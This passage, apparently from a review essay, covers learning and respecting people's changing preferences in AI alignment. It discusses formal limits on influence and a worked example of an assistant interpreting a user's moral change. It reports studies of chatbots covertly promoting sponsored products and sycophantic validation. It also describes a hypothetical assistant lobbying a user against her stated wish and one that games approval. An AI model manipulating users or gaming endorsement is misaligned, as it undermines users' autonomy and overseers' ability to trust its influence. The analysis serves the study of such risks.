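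Suppose the disagreement between Alice's appetite and her concern for her health is 0.6 every evening, and γ is 0.9. Over three evenings, the total is 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486, or about 1.63. If her assistant soothes her so that the disagreement falls to 0.3 and then 0.1, the total is 0.6 + 0.27 + 0.081, or about 0.95. A tolerance of 1 therefore allows the assistant to soothe her but not to leave her alone.

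Kanwal and Tran describe the tolerance as a limit on conflict that the system induces, but their formula also counts conflict the person already had. Subtracting the earlier conflict would fix this, though soothing the person would still score better than being honest. Inner conflict can also be part of moral progress, as when a student becomes convinced that factory farming is wrong but still craves burgers.

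Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person may be when she looks back:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

This time D measures her dissatisfaction with τ, the whole course of events, and ε is a separate tolerance. Her dissatisfaction is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. A man who hates the first month of a language course but is glad at the end would pass.

The person's approval is based on θ_T, her preference state at the last step. The system helped to produce that state, so her approval may be circular. Whether she approves also depends on when the last step is, as the Irish psychiatric patients' changes of mind suggest. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could instead require endorsement over a period of time, and say they chose a single end point for simplicity. A longer period would rule out some short-lived approval, but not the approval of someone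 the system kept influencing throughout.

Bounded influence is the constraint most directly aimed at manipulation. It compares the person's average preference state under the system's policy with her average state under a baseline policy:

Δₜ = d(average θₜ under the policy, average θₜ under the baseline)

sum of Δₜ over all steps ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

The averages are over the different ways events might turn out, and d measures distance. B is a budget for total influence, and δ is meant to limit how fast the system can change a person. Suppose Bob's belief in conspiracy theories would stay at 0.2 under the baseline, but the system would raise it to 0.3, 0.4 and then 0.5. The differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 add up to 0.6. A budget of 0.5 would rule this out, and so would a δ of 0.25.

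Kanwal and Tran intend the formula to limit the speed of change, but it caps Δₜ, which measures the total distance from the baseline at step t. With a δ of 0.25, the system could move Bob by 0.25 overnight, but it could never move him by 0.3, even over ten years. To limit speed, the constraint would have to cap how much Δₜ grows from one step to the next.

Δₜ can also miss changes in Bob's position because it uses averages. If a policy had an equal chance of pushing Bob far to the left or far to the right, his average position would stay in the middle and Δₜ would be zero. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would fix this.

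Kanwal and Tran also constrain what the system does to people's beliefs. For every factual belief that affects someone's preferences, the expected error must not increase from one step to the next:

expected error at step t + 1 ≤ error at step t

They apply this only to facts, not to moral disagreements, and advise caution where the evidence is weak. It would protect Bob from false theories about the weather. Taken literally, it might also forbid a teacher from giving a simplified explanation that slightly misleads pupils until she corrects it a week later.

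The last constraint, empowerment, requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants or her preferences conflict. If a woman can't decide whether to leave her job, for example, the system might help her ask for unpaid leave before it helps her resign. Kanwal and Tran add that a person must remain able to change her beliefs and values. They give no inequality for this constraint.

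Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that someone has to choose the layers, the distance measures, the tolerances, the influence budget and the baseline, and they call these choices partly moral. The choices can also conflict. If Alice's tolerance for inner conflict is 1 and her influence budget is too small to allow soothing her, the system is allowed neither to soothe her nor to leave her alone. The formalism doesn't specify what the system should do if no policy is permitted.

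Calling these constraints meta-preferences is also odd, because nobody has asked the person whether she holds them. A pilgrim who hopes that Mecca will transform him may want a very large influence budget, while someone recovering from life in a sect may want almost none. Letting each person set her own limits would bring the proposal closer to what Ashton and Franklin had in mind, although the system might then influence the limits she sets.

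Kanwal and Tran, who presented this work at a workshop in January 2026, call it a sketch. They haven't trained a system with these constraints or tested them on simulated users or real people. They suggest using the full method only for systems with a lot of influence, so it could be left out of a weather app, for example.

### Asking for reasons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that learners should consider the reasons and values from which people construct their preferences. Ashton and Franklin are both co-authors, and the paper partly develops their earlier view.

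The paper models a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. For example, a woman might have to choose between a democracy where she may be poor and a secure country without political freedom. She first evaluates each country separately for freedom and for security. She then tries to commensurate the two values, or work out how much of one is worth how much of the other. The model allows for her finding no answer. Finally, she decides. A single utility function would have to give each country a score, which would imply that one was better or that they were exactly equal.

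This extra structure could help a learner when someone changes her mind. If the woman stays one year and emigrates the next, a bare ranking records only the reversal. The fuller model could also represent the reason, such as whether she now cares less about freedom or has just lost her job.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when a person's preference rests on a mistake, an AI could serve the preference she would have if she were better informed. They admit that this doesn't help when her values really change, because neither her old values nor her new ones are necessarily better informed. They therefore propose that general assistants instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to negotiate. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, wouldn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and would let her values grow without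 manipulating her.

They argue that developers already do something like this, since the people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether it suits their own tastes. But raters can check a single answer for truthfulness more easily than they can tell whether a year of conversation helped someone develop her values or manipulated her. The ideal of a good assistant includes that distinction but doesn't specify how to draw it. They propose a research agenda and haven't built the assistant they describe.

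*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises meta-preferences more directly, arguing that a theory that adds preferences about preferences still needs outside judgements about which preferences deserve respect. This seems right, because social pressure can produce meta-preferences too. A gay man from a hostile community may wish that he were attracted to women, and a system that deferred to that wish would side with the community against him. The system needs to know why he has the wish in order to treat it with suspicion.

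Edelman and colleagues also think that writing values down as plain text isn't enough. They want "thick" models, which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. If an AI has been told to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the word "helpful" doesn't settle whether the AI should supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

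They also suggest that a system could judge a change in values by whether the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the other person, which explains when each matters. This test would let a learner check more than whether the person approves. It wouldn't cover every acceptable change, though, since someone who comes to love music needn't have been making a mistake before.

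Unlike the other proposals, this one has been tried with people. Edelman and colleagues describe Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman developed earlier. A language model interviewed Americans about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people at first favoured telling her not to have an abortion on biblical grounds, but ended up talking about giving her chances to consult mentors with more life experience.

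Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in a given situation would become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph, which let them identify the values that people considered wisest. In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

That is encouraging evidence that people will accept such a process, but they can think it fair without thinking it captured their values. The interview filters out ideological slogans, and a person who sincerely believes in following the Bible might object that the filter removed her actual value. The interview may also have changed some people's views while helping them express those views, as giving reasons seemed to do in the choice blindness experiments. And the method collects values for a group to use in guiding an AI, so it didn't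 test whether an assistant could follow one person's values as they changed.

Edelman and colleagues hope for assistants that, if a user said she wanted to live healthily, would find out whether she cared about joy and energy or about living as long as possible. They concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. One question they leave open is how to tell whether an assistant is helping someone think about her values or subtly manipulating her.

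## How should a learner interpret a change in someone's moral views?

Suppose Priya uses an AI assistant most days, mainly for cooking and shopping. Every few months it asks her to rate, from 1 to 7, how much she agrees that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. She answers 3 twice, then 6 after some conversations in which chicken farming came up. The assistant plans her meals, so it has to decide how to interpret the change.

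The simplest learner replaces the earlier 3 with the later 6. Many systems wouldn't do this, because, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) reports, most techniques for modelling and evaluating language models ignore changing preferences.

The evidence on moral change suggests a more careful procedure. Before treating 6 as Priya's view, the learner would check whether it is a passing fluctuation, whether she holds the view in private and still holds it later, what caused the change, whether she wanted to be open to that kind of influence, and whether she endorses the change once she knows how it happened. This procedure is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole, though studies support some of its steps. Her endorsement comes last because its value as evidence depends on the other answers, and because asking for it may influence her.

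### Is it a passing fluctuation?

If Priya has a settled disposition, the best guess for her next answer is 4, the average of her three answers so far. If she has changed her mind for good, the best guess is 6.

How surprising the jump is depends on how much her answers usually vary. Suppose they vary randomly around a fixed view with a standard deviation of 1 point. The gap between one answer and the average of two others then has a standard deviation of:

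√(1 + 1/2) ≈ 1.22

A gap of 3 points is almost two and a half times as large, and chance would produce one that big about once in 70 times. If her answers vary by 1.5 points, chance would produce it about once in ten times. Even at the lower rate of one in 70, an assistant tracking a hundred of her opinions should expect one or two gaps this big with no change in her views.

The learner should repeat its questions some weeks apart, and it shouldn't assume that unstable answers are careless. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people who weighed more features of the patients changed their answers more often. The AI models that the researchers trained on these choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher, depending on the model, for people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable.

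Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their earlier choices are the better guide to what they think if they were tired, but the later ones are better if they had worked out what mattered to them. Choices alone can't show which happened, so the learner needs Priya's reasons as well as her numbers. For example, she could explain a 6 by saying "I looked up how long they live" or "I'd just watched a sad film."

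### Does she hold the view in private, and later?

Priya gave her 6 to the assistant soon after talking to it about chickens, so she may have been agreeing to be polite or to end the subject. Her answer to a short survey that the assistant can't see would be better evidence, and so would her shopping. If she also answers 6 on the survey and stops buying cheap chicken, she probably wasn't just complying. Her shopping could still mislead, because the price of chicken may have risen or she may have a new vegetarian flatmate.

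Two weeks is too soon for the last check, given how far the effects of AI persuasion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues measured them again months later. Suppose Priya gives 5, 6 and 5 over the next six months. Her last four answers then average 5.5, and the learner can reasonably conclude that she has internalised a stricter view. That the change lasted doesn't show it was legitimate, since the effects of indoctrination can also last for decades.

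### What caused it, and what part did the assistant play?

The timing is weak evidence that the assistant changed Priya's mind. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people switched to the AI's opposing position in 21.0% of cases and moved away from the AI's position in 19.3%. Priya's assistant could have defended chicken farming and turned her against it.

The learner can ask the person what changed their view. *Just the Facts* asked this of 584 people whose belief in a conspiracy theory had weakened after they talked to an AI. They overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own case, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

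Such answers show what people noticed, and people often don't notice influence. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, most participants were unaware of the assistant's bias and its effect on them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61.2% did, yet only 22.3% of its users reported any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing, it persuaded fewer people, and only 14.6% reported bias.

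Someone therefore has to review the conversations and the assistant's instructions, preferably someone who doesn't work for the company that wrote those instructions. The record should cover the assistant's manner as well as its arguments. In the month-long trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people whose AI validated their feelings more often were more likely to end up preferring an AI for personal matters. This is only a correlation, and people who were already warming to the AI may have told it more about their feelings.

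A record can't show what Priya would have thought without the assistant. Developers could estimate this for users in general by running an experiment with their consent. Suppose, with invented figures, that one version of the assistant answers questions about farming and stops, while another goes on to argue against eating meat. If 10% of users of the first version later move by three points or more, and 16% of users of the second do, the arguing accounts for at least:

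(16 − 10) / 16 = 38%

of the large moves in the second group. This wouldn't establish what happened to Priya, but it is a better starting point than the timing.

Suppose the record shows that she asked whether free-range chickens live better lives. The assistant answered accurately, then added an unrequested argument against eating factory-farmed meat, without mentioning any counterarguments. Nobody had instructed it to persuade her.

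### Did she want to be open to this influence?

When Priya set up the assistant, she wrote, "Tell me uncomfortable facts, but don't lobby me." The answer about free-range chickens respected this meta-preference, but the extra argument violated it.

Most users will have written nothing of the kind, so the learner needs a default. Franklin and colleagues describe an account of autonomy that could supply one. Under it, a preference is suspect if the person can't correctly understand why she has it, because she was unaware of the process that caused it. Preferences that come from learning or deliberate work on one's own character pass this test, while those that come from hidden manipulation or induced addiction fail. Priya knows that she read an argument about chickens, so its influence on her mostly passes, though she may not have noticed that the argument was one-sided.

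People could also express these wishes cheaply while they use a system. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user whose reflective side decides whether to start watching something and whose impulsive side determines how long she continues. The platform wants to maximise her viewing time. Suppose Priya watches celebrity chefs quarrel for 20 minutes whenever she starts, and watches a documentary for 10, although she gets more out of the documentary. If she always accepts documentaries, the platform will do better by offering quarrels unless she turns them down more than half the time, because:

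20 × 0.5 = 10

The user has to give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so this works only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click with no direct benefit to her, can greatly reduce how far ahead she has to look. The result is mathematical and assumes that her interests stay fixed during a session. Still, a "stop persuading me" button would be easy to add to an assistant, and pressing it would give the learner more information than closing the app.

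What people say they want from AI is an imperfect guide to what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 models. Features they hadn't been asked about, such as length and formatting, were linked to the ratings at least as strongly as measures of the seven qualities. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.113 between stated and actual preferences among people who were comfortable with AI. Among those who weren't, the correlation was −0.550, so they tended to choose the opposite of what they said they wanted.

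These gaps suggest that the learner should ask people about concrete cases. "If you ask me about chickens, should I tell you whether I'd eat them?" is a better question than "How much do you value your independence?" But the gaps don't show that the learner should ignore what people say. Someone may ask an assistant not to flatter her because she knows she will reward flattery.

### Does she endorse the change once she knows?

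To give an informed answer, Priya needs to see her earlier answers in her own words, the conversations that seem to have mattered, and the assistant's instructions. *PRISM-X* (2026) shows that it is practical to show people their earlier statements. In 2025, researchers showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, and 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. The 92.0% may slightly overstate agreement, because it is easy to agree with one's own words, and in choice blindness experiments people often agreed with words that weren't theirs.

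Some invented numbers show why the information matters. Suppose that, before hearing whether Priya approves, the learner thinks her change is equally likely to be legitimate or illegitimate. If she approves, then:

probability that the change is legitimate = L / (L + I)

L is the share of people who approve after a legitimate change, and I is the share who approve after an illegitimate one. Suppose 90% and 70% approve when they know nothing about how they changed:

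0.90 / (0.90 + 0.70) = 56%

Priya's approval has hardly told the learner anything, because most people approve either way. Now suppose that disclosure reduces approval slightly among people who changed legitimately, to 85%, and a lot among the others, to 30%:

0.85 / (0.85 + 0.30) = 74%

Disapproval would be stronger evidence. With the same rates, an informed "no" would reduce the probability to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or 18%.

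The starting odds matter too. If the record had revealed a secret instruction to turn users against meat, the learner might have started at 20% instead of 50%. Informed approval would then raise the probability to only 41%:

(0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.30) = 41%

No one has measured these rates for moral views, but the book experiment offers a rough check. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar, and about a third kept it. Salvi and colleagues then told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points among people the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1.2 points, which could be chance, among those who had used the search page. So only about one in seven book-keepers in the persuasion groups gave up their book.

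If disclosure reduced approval of moral changes in the same proportions, 70% would fall to 60% and 90% to 87%. Priya's informed approval would then raise the probability to only 59%. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because the book experiment's figures include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and so had less reason to reconsider. Choosing a book also matters much less than changing a moral view. Still, the calculation suggests that 74% is optimistic and that developers should measure the rates before relying on them.

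A disclosure's effect depends heavily on what it says. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with an AI that took their side. A label warning that the AI might validate them even when they were wrong made them trust the AI less, but it didn't reliably make them less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. One of the researchers' explanations is that people accept a general warning but don't think it applies to them.

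More specific information seems to work better. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98 to 99% of participants already knew they were talking to an AI, so a label saying so added little. Seeing the chatbot's instructions, however, made them argue back more. The researchers warn that this effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and that a company could lie in them, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Priya should therefore see the unrequested argument itself, alongside the best reply to it.

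She should also answer separately about her view and about the assistant, because the disclosure may change only her opinion of the assistant. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a debriefing on an AI's manipulative tactics lowered the control group's ratings of the accuracy of the AI's advice by 0.98 points and their intention to rely on it by 0.61 points.

Familiarity may have the opposite effect. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot and found it more useful with each session, in every version of the experiment. After a year of good recipes, Priya may forgive her assistant more than she would a stranger, which is another reason for someone other than the assistant to ask the questions.

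Suppose she reads everything, then says that she stands by her new view and that the lobbying annoyed her. With the invented rates, the learner can estimate a 74% probability that her change was legitimate. It should also stop lobbying her.

### What the learner should do while it is unsure

At 74%, the learner still has to allow for a one in four chance that the change was illegitimate, so it should keep both of Priya's views in its model. Suppose she has a standing order for cheap chicken at a discount that is no longer open to new customers. The assistant can keep the order, pause it, or cancel it and lose the discount for good. These scores for how well each action serves her are also invented:

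| Action | If the change is legitimate | If it isn't | Average at 56% | Average at 74% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the order | 0 | 10 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Pause it | 8 | 7 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Cancel it | 10 | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

Pausing is the best action at both 56% and 74% because Priya can easily undo it, though it would never be best if the learner knew the answer. Cancelling becomes better only above about 78%. As with Bob's scores, the averages are valid only if the earlier and later Priya use the same scale.

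The calculation applies to decisions Priya has left to the assistant. If she tells it to cancel the order, it should mention the discount and then cancel. An assistant that refused because it might have influenced her would be using its own past misconduct as a reason to overrule her.

When the assistant does act on the new view, it should disclose its own part in it. It might write, "I've paused the chicken because you said 6 in May, after I'd argued for that." It could also encourage Priya to talk to other people, since a cousin who raises chickens, for example, might give her a better reply to the argument than the assistant would. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* suggests that an AI should do this when conversations become emotional, and it seems just as suitable for moral questions.

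Finally, developers shouldn't reward the assistant for Priya's endorsement. The 74% depends on only 30% of people approving after an illegitimate change, and an assistant trained to win approval may learn to raise that 30%. If it reached 85%, the calculation would give 50% again, and approval would no longer be evidence that a change was legitimate. So the people who collect these answers should keep them out of the training data, and should also check the record before using them to decide how much freedom the assistant gets.

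### Four objections

Priya's assistant could also change her wish not to be lobbied. In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people talked for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In the month-long trial, the share of all participants who would choose a human for personal matters fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. A preference about whom to confide in affects whose influence a person will be exposed to, though it isn't quite a meta-preference.

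The learner can ask the same questions about a change in Priya's meta-preferences, but this can lead to a regress, since she may also have preferences about how those change. A practical way to stop the regress is for the assistant to comply at once if she asks for more protection from influence, but to wait a few weeks if she asks for less, and then make the change only if she confirms it somewhere the assistant can't reach her. This slightly favours her earlier preferences, but if she really has become more open to argument, she misses only a few weeks of attempts to persuade her.

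People also differ over which influences they welcome. Priya's brother, for example, may love an assistant that argues with him. In the emotional support experiments, people rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI, although an automated analysis found its replies equally empathetic whether or not they had chosen it. Because the same behaviour can be welcome to one person and not to another, a single rule for everyone would serve many people badly.

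This is a good reason to let people set their own limits, but their choices can't be the only safeguard. In the same experiments, talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI again, whether or not they had wanted one at first. Choosing the influence made it more pleasant, but it still affected them. Some rules, such as those against lying and hidden instructions, should therefore apply to Priya's brother too. People also approve at different rates, so if he approves of nearly everything that happens to him, his approval should count for less than hers.

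A third objection is that asking people about their values changes those values. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly construct their preferences when asked. Patients and doctors can view the same treatment differently depending on whether they hear its survival rate or its death rate, and people's preferences can depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats this as an advantage, and uses guided conversation to help people turn vague values into definite preferences. That may do Priya good if she wants that kind of help, but if she only wanted a shopping list, the learner has started a process she didn't ask for.

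No method of asking avoids this entirely. The learner can ask rarely, vary the wording, and rely on her purchases where they are informative. Developers can also leave a randomly chosen group of users unquestioned and compare what the two groups later buy. If people who regularly answer questions about meat buy less of it than the unquestioned group, the learner should count the questions as part of the assistant's influence when it infers what caused the change.

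The last objection is that this caution could block moral growth. If Priya has heard a good argument and accepted it, a learner that keeps her old answer of 3 in its model may go on suggesting chicken for months. To reduce this risk, the caution should restrict only what the assistant does on its own initiative, never what Priya decides, and the learner should give her old view less weight each time she repeats the new one. After she has answered 6, 5, 6 and 5 over half a year and approved of the change with the record in front of her, the learner has little reason to keep planning around the 3.

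These limits don't fully answer the objection, because Priya isn't the only one affected. If factory farming is as bad as she now thinks, the delay harms animals, and the procedure doesn't take them into account. It checks how her view changed, but not whether it is right. A developer who is convinced that it is right will be tempted to skip the checks. But they should want the checks here if they would want them had Priya instead gone from 6 to 3 after the same number of conversations, with an assistant that had volunteered an argument for cheap chicken.
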